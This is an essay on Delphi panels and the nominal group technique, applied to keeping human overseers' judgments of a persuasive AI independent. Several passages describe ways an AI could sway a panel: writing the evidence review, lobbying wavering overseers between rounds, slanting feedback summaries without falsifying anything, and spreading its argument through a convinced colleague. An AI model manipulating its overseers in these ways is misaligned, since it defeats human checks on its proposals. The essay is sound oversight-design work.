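# Delphi and nominal group procedures for keeping human overseers' judgments independent of each other and of a persuasive AI

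## How the Delphi method and the nominal group technique work

The Delphi method and the nominal group technique are procedures for drawing one judgment from a group of people while limiting how far the members sway each other. In both, each person commits to an answer in private before hearing anyone else's. A Delphi panel then continues by anonymous questionnaire, often without ever meeting, while a nominal group meets in one room under rules about who speaks and when. Delphi began as a tool for military forecasting. According to *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023), it has been used most in medicine since the 1980s, for tasks such as writing clinical guidelines and deciding what a drug trial should measure.

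Suppose an AI system argues for a course of action and may reason better than the people who have to accept or refuse it. The organisation using it will probably ask several overseers to judge the argument. An overseer is a person whose judgment decides, alone or with others, whether an AI's proposal or argument goes through. The organisation treats the overseers' agreement as a check, on the theory that several people are less likely than one to miss a flaw. But that only works if they do not all make the same mistake. Overseers can pick up mistakes from each other, as committee members do, and they can also all pick up the same mistake from the AI. The inventors of Delphi and the nominal group technique were trying to solve the first problem. They did not write about AI, so applying their procedures to a panel of AI overseers requires inference.

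### Delphi at RAND

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank that advised the US military. RAND staff had already spent some years working on better statistics for combining expert opinions. The new element was to question the same experts several times and show them a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Dalkey (1969) dates this to 1953 in *The Delphi Method*. He thought the name misleading because there is little oracular about the procedure.

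In the first Delphi study, seven experts estimated how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut US munitions output by a given amount. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, and their first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, reports that the experts also had to choose the industrial targets, and that they answered five questionnaires at roughly weekly intervals. After the first questionnaire, an interviewer had each expert reproduce the reasoning behind the estimate and break it down by industry. Further interviews after the third questionnaire cleared up ambiguities. The final estimates ranged from 167 to 360. (Brown gives the final ratio of highest to lowest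 as about 3 to 1, slightly wider than these figures imply.) The experts' target lists had only the steel industry in common, so experts with similar final estimates had quite different bombing campaigns in mind.

In the journal article *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described a study that RAND had kept secret for ten years. They gave the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

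By 1969 Dalkey had reduced the method to three features, each addressing a fault of ordinary meetings. The first, anonymity, is meant to limit the influence of dominant individuals. Group opinion tends to follow whoever talks most, and Dalkey saw very little correlation between how hard people talk and how much they know. Panellists therefore answer by questionnaire, and nobody learns who gave which answer. The second, controlled feedback, means that panellists learn of each other's answers only through a summary that the organisers write between rounds. Dalkey intended it to reduce "noise", the large share of talk in any meeting that serves personal or group interests and doesn't help solve the problem. The third, the statistical group response, is the panel's answer, which the organisers compute from everyone's final answers, usually as the median. Nobody has to agree to a common position,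 so there is less pressure to conform, and every member's opinion has some part in the result.

The inventors were also concerned about persuasion. Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, whom Brown quotes, counted "specious persuasion" among the influences that Delphi reduces by doing away with the committee. Dalkey and Helmer similarly complained that face-to-face confrontation leaves experts with "a predisposition to be swayed by persuasively stated opinions of others" (quoted on the website Sustainability Methods). They meant persuasion by other panel members. An anonymous questionnaire limits this quite well, because a persuasive panellist cannot address the others directly and gets only a line or two in a summary.

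### A Delphi exercise from start to finish

The facilitator, who may be one person or a team, sets the questions, collects the answers and writes the summaries. Brown works through a complete exercise with the question "What will the world population be in the year 2000?", which she simplified from a 1964 RAND study. The facilitator first picks the panel, in this case specialists in sociology, demography and population growth, and then sends them four questionnaires in turn.

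1. Each panellist writes down an estimate, and also a rating from 1 to 4 of their own competence on this question compared with the others in the set. The facilitator works out the median and the interquartile range, meaning the span that holds the middle half of the answers.
2. Panellists see those figures, revise their estimates if they want to, and give reasons. In Brown's example, those with low estimates pointed to birth control, rising prosperity, better education in developing countries, and losses from war and disease. Those with high estimates pointed to medical advances, slow acceptance of birth control, better farming, and a world government that would share out food efficiently.
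3. The facilitator sends out the new median and range with a summary of the reasons on each side. Panellists now criticise the reasons, and state which ones fail to convince them and why. By this stage they were arguing about components: how far the death rate would fall from 19 per thousand (estimates ran from 10 to 17) and the birth rate from 36 (15 to 26).
4. The figures go out again, together with the counter-arguments and an account of the majority and minority views on birth and death rates. Each panellist gives a final estimate and may change the competence rating. The median of the final estimates is the group's answer.

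The founders' other accounts differ on who has to explain their answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which the facilitator invites only panellists outside the interquartile range to defend their answers or reconsider them. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) has the same rule, and the outliers' justifications go back to the panel for rebuttal. This saves work, but it puts the whole burden of explanation on dissenters, because panellists near the median never have to give reasons. If an AI's argument misled all but one panellist, that person would be an outlier and would have to write a defence, but their reasons would at least reach the rest of the panel.

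Delphi practice today is looser. Khodyakov and colleagues, whose manual draws on more than 40 Delphi studies, describe a "Round 0" of open questions in which panellists say what the panel should consider. Rating scales often replace numerical estimates, and panellists may get a personal report comparing their answers with the group's. The facilitator stops when answers are stable, when the panel meets a definition of consensus (such as 75% of ratings above 7 on a nine-point scale), or after a fixed number of rounds. Published studies have used two to seven rounds. Two or three are generally enough, and further rounds lead panellists to drop out or remaining dissenters to give in just to finish.

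Researchers disagree about what the Delphi method is for. Dalkey wrote in 1967 that the organisers make no particular attempt at unanimity and that a spread of opinions in the last round is the normal outcome. Khodyakov and colleagues describe classical Delphi as a way to establish consensus and reduce variance, and they assign the mapping of disagreement to a separate type, the policy Delphi. This matters for overseers because a facilitator who seeks consensus has a reason to keep going until the last objector gives in, even though the objector may be right.

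Two variants are common. A real-time Delphi has no rounds. Panellists log in at any time, see a running summary of the answers so far, and change their own as often as they want. An "estimate, talk, estimate" panel holds a moderated discussion between two private ratings. In the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, for example, 9 to 18 clinicians rate medical treatments, meet for a day or two to discuss the ones they disagree on, and rate them again.

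### The nominal group technique

André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven published the nominal group technique in 1971 as a method for planning programmes. Research on brainstorming had already found that people working alone produce more ideas in total than the same number of people talking together. Delbecq and Van de Ven wanted to keep that advantage and still hold a meeting, partly because people who have met are more likely to support the result.

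McMillan, King and Tully (2016), in *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques*, divide the classic nominal group technique into four stages: silent generation, round robin, clarification, and voting or ranking. The facilitator hands out a written question, and for about ten minutes everyone writes down ideas without speaking. Then the facilitator goes round the table and writes each idea on a flip chart in the words of the person who offered it. Nobody debates the ideas yet, though people can add new ones that occur to them as they listen. This takes perhaps 15 to 30 minutes. In the clarification stage, which is somewhat longer, members ask what an idea means or why someone put it forward. The group may merge duplicates, but it does not throw ideas out. The facilitator's job is to keep the talk neutral and stop it from settling on one item. Finally, each member ranks the ideas,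 and the facilitator adds up the ranks. Dunham (1998), in *Nominal Group Technique*, a users' guide that relies heavily on a 1975 book by the inventors, states that members vote in private and that these votes settle the decision.

Members of a nominal group work privately at the start, discuss their ideas openly in the middle, and vote privately at the end. The procedure is much quicker than Delphi because it fits into an afternoon, and a member who has misread the question finds out within minutes. However, it isn't anonymous, since everyone at the table knows whose idea is whose. The private ballot lets members vote without the boss watching, but by then they have all heard what the boss thinks.

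The term "nominal group" causes some confusion because psychologists also use it for people who never interact and are a group only because a researcher averages their answers. A clearer name for that is a statistical group. A group that talks freely and reaches its answer together, like most committees, is an interacting group. The nominal group technique and Delphi both fall between the two.

The two procedures also suit different tasks. Delphi developed around numerical estimates and the nominal group technique around lists. An organisation that wanted to know how likely an AI's plan is to work would more naturally run a Delphi panel. If it wanted to know everything that could go wrong with the plan, it would do better to use the nominal group technique.

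### Seven overseers

Suppose an AI recommends that a city change the way it tests its drinking water. Seven overseers read the case for the change, and each privately rates, from 0 to 100, their confidence that the city should accept the recommendation. The city has decided in advance to accept it if the group's answer is 50 or more. After the first round, the facilitator sends everyone the median and the quartiles (the ends of the interquartile range), and the overseers rate the recommendation again. Each rating in the second row is from the same overseer as the rating above it.

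| | Ratings | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 20, 35, 40, 45, 60, 70, 90 | 45 | 35 and 70 |
| Round 2 | 30, 40, 42, 45, 55, 60, 90 | 45 | 40 and 60 |

Five overseers moved their ratings towards 45, and two kept theirs the same. The middle half of the ratings spans 20 points in the second round, down from 35. This narrowing of the spread of answers between rounds is called convergence, whether or not the answers get closer to the truth. The group's answer has not changed, and the city refuses the recommendation in either round.

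Dalkey explains why this can happen. If every panellist moved to the median, they would all agree and the median would stay the same. For the median to change, somebody has to cross it. In a closely divided panel, one person crossing can be enough. In the first row, if the overseer at 20 moved to 65 and nobody else changed their estimate, the median would rise from 45 to 60 and the city would accept.

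The choice of statistic also matters. The mean of the first row is 51.4 and the mean of the second is 51.7, so a city using the mean would have accepted the recommendation both times. Had the overseer at 90 said 70 instead, both means would have been just under 49. The median would still have been 45, because it depends only on which side of the middle that overseer falls. If an AI wins over one person completely, a median limits the damage to one vote, though one vote was enough to tip this panel when an overseer went from 20 to 65.

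Dalkey also argued for the median on the grounds that, wherever the truth lies, the median is at least as close to it as half of the individual answers are. He called this a near-tautology and a very weak statement. It makes the median a safer choice than the answer of one panellist picked at random, but it doesn't ensure that the median is accurate.

Dalkey listed three influences at work in any Delphi panel that could explain why the five overseers changed their answers: social pressure, which anonymity reduces but does not remove; thinking about the problem a second time; and information from the feedback. He could not tell how much each contributed, and in one RAND exercise a control group that got no feedback converged about as much as the panel that did. This affects how to read the second row of the table. When seven people give similar answers privately in the first round, their agreement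 is some evidence that they are near the truth. Agreement is weaker evidence when they converge after seeing a median, and Dalkey warned in 1969 against treating it as a sign of accuracy.

### What independence means

People use "independence" to mean two different things, and the difference matters a great deal when an AI is involved. One is isolation, which means that participants can't hear each other. INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment*, an archive photograph of a RAND session, shows participants in separate cubicles. According to its caption, the cubicles were used because independent, anonymous opinions were important. Any organisation with enough separate rooms can isolate participants in this way.

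Agreement among judgments is valuable when the judgments are independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated once the true answer is given. Suppose the right rating for the water-testing plan, given all the facts, was 30. The overseer who said 45 was 15 points too high. If the judgments are independent, knowing this doesn't help predict whether the other six were too high or too low. Overseers can agree and still be independent in this sense, as when two of them say 30 because both found the same real flaw.

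Error correlation measures how far a pair of judges falls short of independence. It is a measure of how strongly they tend to err in the same direction on the same questions, from 0, where their errors are unrelated, to 1, where their errors are identical. People who trained in the same place or read the same newspaper will have somewhat correlated errors even if they have never met. Dalkey's subjects, students guessing almanac figures, missed by more than random scatter around the truth would explain, so something was pushing their guesses in the same direction. Dalkey also pointed out that a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one of its members, as well as at least as much information.

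Suppose the AI's written case for the plan contains a clever, mistaken argument that adds 15 points to every overseer's rating. Without it, they would have given ratings of 5, 20, 25, 30, 45, 55 and 75, with a median of 30. With it, they give the ratings in the first row of the table. The spread is the same in both cases, so the facilitator couldn't detect the shift from the figures, and it could happen even if the seven overseers worked in separate rooms. If the size of the shift varied from one recommendation to the next, their errors would rise and fall together, giving a high error correlation. This is correlated persuasion, in which one source moves several overseers the same way and makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. At a high enough correlation, seven overseers can provide little more evidence than two independent ones.

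Delphi gives up some independence after the first round. By the second, every panellist has seen the same median and summary of reasons, so any mistake in them can spread to everyone. The founders accepted this because they wanted panellists to have the information in the feedback. A nominal group loses independence in the same way when the facilitator starts writing on the flip chart. In both procedures, only the first private answers are free of the other members' influence, and neither procedure protects those answers from the influence of whatever everyone read beforehand.

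### Where an AI could reach the panel

A persuasive AI could influence the overseers before their first judgment, between rounds, through the feedback, and in the discussion. None of the sources on Delphi or nominal groups describes the problem this way, so what follows is an inference from how the procedures work.

Overseers cannot judge an argument they have not read, so contact with the AI's case before the first judgment is hard to avoid. The case may reach them as a public message, which everyone sees and knows that everyone has seen, or as private messages, which each go to one overseer and may differ. In the RAND/UCLA method, panellists also get a review of the evidence before they rate anything. If an AI wrote that review, it would shape what every overseer took to be the background facts before any of them had an opinion to defend. The wording of the questions could also influence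 them. The silent writing at the start of a nominal group does not prevent either kind of influence, because it comes after the briefing.

Overseers' exposure to the AI between rounds depends on how long the gaps are. The first Delphi experts had about a week between questionnaires, and the panels in RAND's 1964 forecasting study had about two months. If the AI stays available to answer each overseer's questions during that time, it can keep making its case, and it may learn from the questions who is wavering. Brown suggests letting panellists ask for facts that would help with their estimates, and having a "resource analyst" look up the answers and pass them to the whole panel. An AI would be an obvious candidate for that job today, which would give it a formal role between rounds. A nominal group finishes in one sitting, so it leaves hardly any such gap.

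The feedback is a single text that reaches the whole panel with the authority of the procedure. McKiernan, in *Delphi Method*, notes that the facilitator filters out what is not relevant to the group, and warns of facilitators who covertly use this position to steer a group towards an outcome they have chosen in advance. *The Delphi method*, from OTexts' online forecasting textbook, describes a similar power more favourably, saying that the facilitator can direct the experts' attention to where it is most needed, for example to answers outside the interquartile range. Both describe human facilitators, but people now use software to read and summarise hundreds of comments, and ExpertLens, RAND's online Delphi platform, already uses AI to work out from panellists' comments why they agree or disagree. If the AI that wrote the summary were the one whose proposal was under review, or a closely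 related model, it could mislead the panel without falsifying anything, for example by giving the best objection half a sentence and the weakest a paragraph.

A classical Delphi panel has no discussion, so an AI could influence overseers through discussion only in a nominal group's clarification stage, in an estimate-talk-estimate meeting, or on an online board like the one ExpertLens provides. The AI might take part directly by answering questions about its proposal. An overseer it had convinced could also repeat its argument to the others, who would hear it from a colleague and might not know it came from the AI.

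## The case for keeping overseers apart until they have judged

Overseers who never talk to each other cannot pass on each other's mistakes. An organisation could therefore have each overseer read the AI's case alone and submit a private rating, then take the median as the panel's answer. It could also send back a summary and ask for second ratings, as in Delphi, still without open discussion. The research behind this arrangement is about experts, students and forecasters, so applying it to overseers of an AI is again an inference.

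### What goes wrong in meetings

Dalkey blamed dominant talkers, irrelevant talk and pressure to conform for the poor judgments of committees. On a panel of overseers, a dominant talker's errors would count for more than anyone else's. If how much people talk has little to do with how much they know, as Dalkey thought, a panel of seven that follows its most talkative member may judge no better than one overseer picked at random. Irrelevant talk wastes time, and it can also bias a group because it often sounds relevant. For example, an overseer whose department would gain staff under the AI's plan can argue for it in purely technical language. Pressure to conform stops overseers from raising some objections.

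Dalkey's own comparison of meetings with questionnaires was small. Two groups of five graduate students each answered 20 factual questions, half by discussion and half by Delphi. The Delphi answer was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion answer on 7, a margin that could easily be due to chance. Dalkey relied on the psychologist Solomon Asch for evidence about conformity.

In an experiment that Asch described in *Scientific American* in 1955, seven to nine students sat together and said aloud, in turn, which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Only one of them was a real subject, and he answered at or near the end. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People who did the task alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 subjects went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, though about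 a quarter of them never did. When one other person gave the right answer, errors fell by about three-quarters.

Asch's subjects had the right answer in front of their eyes. An overseer who is weighing a long argument from an AI has nothing so plain to hold on to, and may find a unanimous panel harder to resist. (Real panels are seldom unanimous, however, and Asch's results suggest that a single ally makes a great difference.)

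Anonymity only partly prevents conformity. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a 1955 replication by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, who distinguished two reasons for conforming. People may want to avoid disapproval, or they may treat other people's answers as evidence. Subjects who answered anonymously conformed significantly less than subjects who could see each other, but they still conformed. A Delphi panellist has little disapproval to fear but still has a reason to treat the median as evidence.

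### Speaking in turn

Taking other people's answers as evidence is reasonable, but it can lead a whole panel to the wrong answer if the members speak one after another. Economists described how this happens in two 1992 papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

Suppose seven overseers have each studied the water-testing plan. Each has a 70% chance of reaching the right verdict, and their errors are independent. They go round the table saying "accept" or "refuse", and each is trying only to be right.

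1. The first overseer announces her own verdict, "accept".
2. The second also reached "accept" and says so. Had he reached "refuse", the two opinions would have cancelled out, and he would have trusted his own.
3. The third privately thinks the city should refuse. But two equally good judges have said "accept", so the odds favour accepting, and she says "accept" too.
4. The fourth realises that the third would have said "accept" whatever she thought. Her answer tells him nothing, so he is in the same position as she was, and he also follows the first two.

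Everyone after that does the same. The minutes record seven votes to accept, but those votes reflect the private opinions of only two people. This is an information cascade. It can happen without timid members or a dominant talker, and each person in it is reasoning correctly.

The first two overseers will both be wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they disagree, the process starts again with the next two. Overall, a panel of seven that speaks in turn reaches the wrong majority about 17% of the time, compared with 13% if the members vote separately. With 21 overseers, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time if they voted separately, but still about 16% of the time if they spoke in turn, because the later speakers add almost nothing.

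The remedy is to have everyone write down a verdict before anyone speaks, which takes little effort and puts all seven opinions on record. The silent stage of a nominal group and the first round of a Delphi panel both work this way.

### Seeing other people's numbers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, came close to testing whether overseers could safely exchange ratings if nobody made speeches or went first. They recruited 144 students in Zurich for 12 sessions of 12 people, who sat in separate cubicles. The students estimated six quantities, including the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy and the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and were paid for every estimate within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones, but not for agreeing with other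 people.

In each session, the students answered two questions without seeing each other's answers. On two others, they saw the average of all 12 answers between estimates, and on the remaining two they saw every individual estimate, along with a graph of how each person's answers had changed. Nobody gave reasons or could try to persuade anyone.

When the students saw other people's estimates, their own converged strongly, but the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers, and sometimes outside it. These students became more confident than those who saw no one else's estimates.

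People can move closer together without making their average more or less accurate. This follows from an identity that Lorenz and colleagues call the diversity prediction theorem: the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the right rating for a plan is 30 and three overseers give it 20, 45 and 70. After seeing each other's ratings, they change to 35, 45 and 55, which leaves their average at 45.

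| | Ratings | Average | Squared error of average | Average squared error of individuals | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20, 45, 70 | 45 | 225 | 642 | 417 |
| After | 35, 45, 55 | 45 | 225 | 292 | 67 |

Two of the three overseers are now closer to the truth, and the third is no further away. Yet the average is still 15 points too high, and the right answer, which was within the range of ratings before, is now below all of them. An official who saw only the second set of ratings would probably rule out 30.

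The word "undermine" in the study's title is a little strong, because the groups' estimates did not get worse. Becker reports that Simon Farrell's later reanalysis found that individual students had become more accurate, as the identity implies. Collective error even fell slightly when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attributed this to the particular questions, on which most students guessed too low and a few enormous guesses made the average too high, so seeing it pulled students in the right direction. On the murder question, for example, the true number was 198, the median first guess was 170 and the average was 838.

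However, agreement did become a weaker sign of accuracy. This is a serious loss for an organisation that uses agreement among overseers as its check on an AI. Even without this effect, agreement may be a poor guide. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared expert judgments with actual outcomes and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well their panel performed.

### The reply from larger networks

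Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published the main reply to Lorenz and colleagues in 2017. They argued that social influence can make a crowd more accurate, provided that no member is too central. They recruited 1,360 people online and put most of them into networks of 40. Everyone in a decentralised network had the same number of connections, while in a centralised network one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest. All participants first made a private estimate, such as the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. People in the networks then saw the average estimate of those they were connected to and revised their own, twice. A control group revised its estimates without seeing anyone else's.

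In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, but the average error of individuals also fell by 23%, and the errors of the group's median and mean fell by 12% and 10%. The control group's median and mean did not improve significantly, so second thoughts alone cannot explain the gain. Becker and his co-authors think that Lorenz and colleagues missed this effect because their experiment was too small to detect it.

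Groups in the centralised networks did not reliably become more accurate. When the central person's estimate pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the group's mean estimate fell by 43%, but when it pulled it away, the error rose by 19%.

Becker takes these results as an argument against trying to maximise independence, but they give little support for meetings. The participants first judged privately and then saw only a number. That is close to what a Delphi panellist sees, and very different from a committee, where the chair or the best talker easily becomes the main influence on everyone else. The results count against a rule that overseers should never see each other's ratings, but fit quite well with one that has them judge alone first and then see an anonymous summary.

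Decentralised influence is not always better than centralised influence. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better with decentralised influence when first estimates were spread fairly evenly around a centre. They did better with centralised influence when a few estimates were far too high, because an equally weighted average counts those estimates as much as the rest. A mathematical model in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) led to a similar conclusion, that the effect of influence depends on how diverse and accurate the crowd is initially.

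Overseers who rate a plan from 0 to 100 cannot be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and taking the median would reduce the effect of extreme ratings. Their panel is therefore probably similar to the cases where decentralised influence does better. This would be less safe to assume if they were estimating something without an upper limit, such as the cost of an accident.

### Who changes their mind

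Becker and his co-authors attribute the improvement to the fact that people whose first estimates were more accurate revised them less, which gave them more influence on the final average. The correlation between a person's initial error and the size of their revision was 0.41. Part of this correlation arises because people who are far from the truth also tend to be far from their neighbours, but it was still 0.25 after allowing for that.

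Delphi researchers had long had a similar idea, called the theory of errors. According to this theory, better-informed panellists keep their ratings while less informed ones move towards the median, which shifts the median towards the truth. Suppose the right rating is 30. Two well-informed overseers say 30 and two poorly informed ones say 70, so the median is 50. After seeing the median, the well-informed pair keep their ratings and the other two lower theirs to 60. The new median is 45. But if the right rating were 70 and the two who kept their ratings were the misinformed ones, the same changes would move the median further from the truth.

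Dalkey's experiments gave the theory some support. People who kept their first answers ("holdouts") tended to have been more accurate at the start than people who changed them ("swingers"). Among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth also moved more. But the median pulled answers much more strongly than the truth did. Dalkey concluded that his panels had converged too much for the small gain in accuracy. He suggested telling each panellist only where their answer ranked among the others, so that they would have no median to aim at. He also found that when a panel's first answer was already very accurate, another round tended to make it worse.

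In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* (1996), Gene Rowe and George Wright thought that researchers had paid too much attention to whether Delphi works as a whole and too little to what makes a panellist change a forecast. In their test, the panellists whose first forecasts were most accurate changed them less than the others did, as the theory predicts.

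The theory needs people to have some sense of how much they know. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a version of Delphi on questions that suggest a single compelling but wrong answer, and groups easily went wrong. Participants who began by admitting they were unsure learned more from the others than those who began with a confident wrong answer, so on such questions some of the holdouts are people who were misled by the question.

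In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) looked for the conditions that produce "virtuous" opinion change, in which people change their minds for the better. They wanted to know how large a panel should be, but earlier studies had been too small to answer this. In one study of panels of 3, 7 and 11, the larger panels were slightly less accurate, though their members were more confident. Another, with a single panel of each size from 5 to 11, found no consistent pattern. Bolger and colleagues calculated that a proper comparison of panels of 5 and 9 would need 840 people.

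The researchers avoided this problem by simulating the panels. Each of 252 participants made ten yes-or-no forecasts about current events, then saw answers and reasons that the researchers had collected earlier from other people but presented as coming from fellow panellists. The simulated panels had 7, 10, 13, 16 or 19 members, counting the participant. Two-thirds of the answers shown always contradicted the participant's own.

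Despite this, participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly balanced, so accuracy did not improve overall. Panel size had a small effect on how often people changed their answers. They did so less in panels of 10 than in panels of 7, and then more again as panels grew from 13 to 19. Bolger and colleagues speculate that people weigh the arguments in a small panel, have too much to read in a medium one, and follow the majority in a large one. Panel size had no detectable effect on whether the changes were improvements. Less confident participants were no more likely to change their answers, although they had been in an earlier study of football forecasters by Bolger and other co-authors.

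The experiment was a harsh test of Delphi feedback because, on eight of the ten questions, most participants were initially right and were then shown a majority for the wrong answer. A real panel would usually have shown them a majority for the right one, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether honest feedback helps. The results do suggest that people who read contrary opinions privately are far harder to sway than the students who heard them aloud in Asch's experiments, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, reviewed the wider literature and concluded that changes of opinion are most likely to be appropriate when a group has varied members and protects minority opinions. An organisation can arrange both without holding a meeting.

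### Where the errors come from

In nearly all the experiments behind this case, participants were cut off from outside information and influence. Dalkey's students had only what they already knew to go on, and Lorenz and colleagues deliberately excluded persuasion. Under those conditions, people bring their own errors, and if the errors differ, many cancel out as long as nobody spreads them.

The case for keeping overseers apart assumes that the harmful influence comes from other panellists. Separation works best if the overseers' errors are still largely unrelated when they submit their first ratings, and it cannot ensure this if the same AI has already misled them all.

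## The case for letting overseers talk after they have judged

Keeping overseers apart stops them from spreading mistakes to each other, but it also stops them from correcting each other. Some designers of expert panels therefore prefer the "estimate, talk, estimate" order, in which members judge privately, discuss, and then judge privately again. The first judgments are as independent as those of people who never meet, and the discussion lets everyone use what the others have noticed. Most of the evidence for this order comes from experiments on estimates, hiring decisions and forecasts, not on overseers of an AI.

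### What a median leaves out

Suppose three overseers read the AI's case for the new water tests. All three see that the tests are cheaper, are faster and need fewer staff, but that the laboratories would have to buy new equipment. Each also finds one flaw that the other two miss. One sees that the savings count the same item twice, another that the sensors are unreliable in cold weather, and the third that the trial left out the city's oldest pipes. For simplicity, suppose every point counts equally and each rating is the percentage of points in the plan's favour.

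| | Points for | Points against | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each overseer alone | 3 | 2 | 60 |
| All three together | 3 | 4 | 43 |

The median of the private ratings is 60, so the city accepts a plan that every overseer would refuse if they knew what the other two know. The mean is also 60. Recruiting more people wouldn't help, because a hundred overseers who each found one of the three flaws would still have a median of 60. Averaging cancels errors when some ratings are too high and others too low, but here all of them are too high because each overseer has seen only part of the case against the plan.

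*Group Decisions based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting* (2020) describes a case in which three people decide whether a suspect is guilty. Their combined separate votes give a guilty verdict, even when weighted by confidence. But if they shared all their evidence, they might find that most of it pointed to innocence.

Delphi panellists can exchange reasons through the facilitator's summary, but in the founders' 1967 version only outliers have to explain themselves, so three overseers who gave the same rating would never have to mention the flaws. Brown's version, which asks everyone for reasons, would work better here, provided the facilitator kept all three flaws in the summary. Even then, an overseer who didn't see why the double counting mattered would have to wait a round for an answer that a colleague could give in a minute face to face.

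### Facts that only one person knows

Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. The group's combined facts favour one answer, but each member's share favours another. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups could solve such a problem by talking, using a simulated political caucus in which each group had to choose the best candidate. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. According to Collins's course notes, *Group decision making*, groups rarely did so when the researchers divided the facts so that each member's share favoured a weaker candidate.

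This suggests that overseers need to do more than sit down together. Stasser and Titus's explanation was that people mostly discuss what they all know already and what supports the choice they already favour. Probability accounts for part of this. Suppose each member of a group of seven has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all seven know then has a 92% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁷), compared with 30% for a fact that only one of them knows.

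In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to discuss three cities by text chat and choose one to host a sporting event. Taken together, the 30 available facts clearly favored one city, but each member's own list made the same wrong city look best. Among the groups that had no help, 31% chose the right city, about the rate expected from choosing at random. Every member added at least one new fact in only 39% of these groups.

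Those groups left out facts, and they also made poor use of the facts they did discuss. If they had added up the good and bad points from their own discussions, 60% of them would have chosen correctly. Across the experiment, groups' choices depended most on what they had heard about the city that looked best at the start.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, found a similar failure rate among groups of three who were choosing between job candidates. There were six facts about the best candidate that only one member knew, and groups without help mentioned 1.7 of them on average. All three members ended up choosing that candidate in 32.6% of these groups. With an AI facilitator that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and questioned early agreement, the figure rose to 56.5%. The facilitator in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment,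 an older model that intervened on a timer, got more people to contribute but did not lead to more correct choices. An AI facilitator would also give an AI another way to influence a panel of overseers. (The one that Córdova and colleagues used could hardly steer anyone towards a favourite, since it had no data on the candidates.)

### Writing before talking

The hidden-profile results count against unstructured meetings, but they also suggest how to run better ones. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their time on facts that all three members knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that only some members knew.

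*Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, which draws on a 2004 review, reports that people are more likely to mention such facts if told to recall what they know before the meeting. Groups whose members disagree also share more of them. Both findings support having people work privately first, because this gives them time to recall what they know and lets them form different opinions.

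A private verdict is not enough, though. Córdova and colleagues had every participant record a choice before the chat began, and two-thirds of the groups without help still failed. Overseers would probably also have to write down their reasons and read them out. A nominal group starts this way, so the overseer who had noticed the double counting would get it onto the flip chart whether or not the others thought it important.

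Van de Ven and Delbecq, who invented the nominal group technique, compared it with Delphi panels and ordinary discussion groups in *The Effectiveness of Nominal, Delphi, and Interacting Group Decision Making Processes* (1974). They judged each procedure by how many different ideas the group produced and how satisfied its members were. Nominal groups produced more ideas than discussion groups, and their members took part more evenly and were more satisfied with the result. Delphi panels produced nearly as many ideas as nominal groups, but their members were less satisfied.

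Van de Ven and Delbecq could not measure accuracy because they asked the groups to draw up a job description, which has no correct answer. Their result supports using the technique to list everything that might be wrong with an AI's plan. It is not evidence that overseers would then reach the right verdict, and Alsobay and colleagues' experiment shows that a group can raise more facts without choosing better.

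### Discussion and accuracy

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) measured accuracy with 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. Everyone wrote down private answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

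The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Answering a second time cannot explain this, because the error of the average fell by less than 3% on questions that nobody had discussed. The agreed answers were also more accurate than any of the seven formulas the researchers tried for combining each group's first answers, including the mean and the median. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants reported that sharing arguments had helped them most in reaching agreement. Lorenz and colleagues' students, who saw numbers but no reasons, had made no such gain in accuracy.

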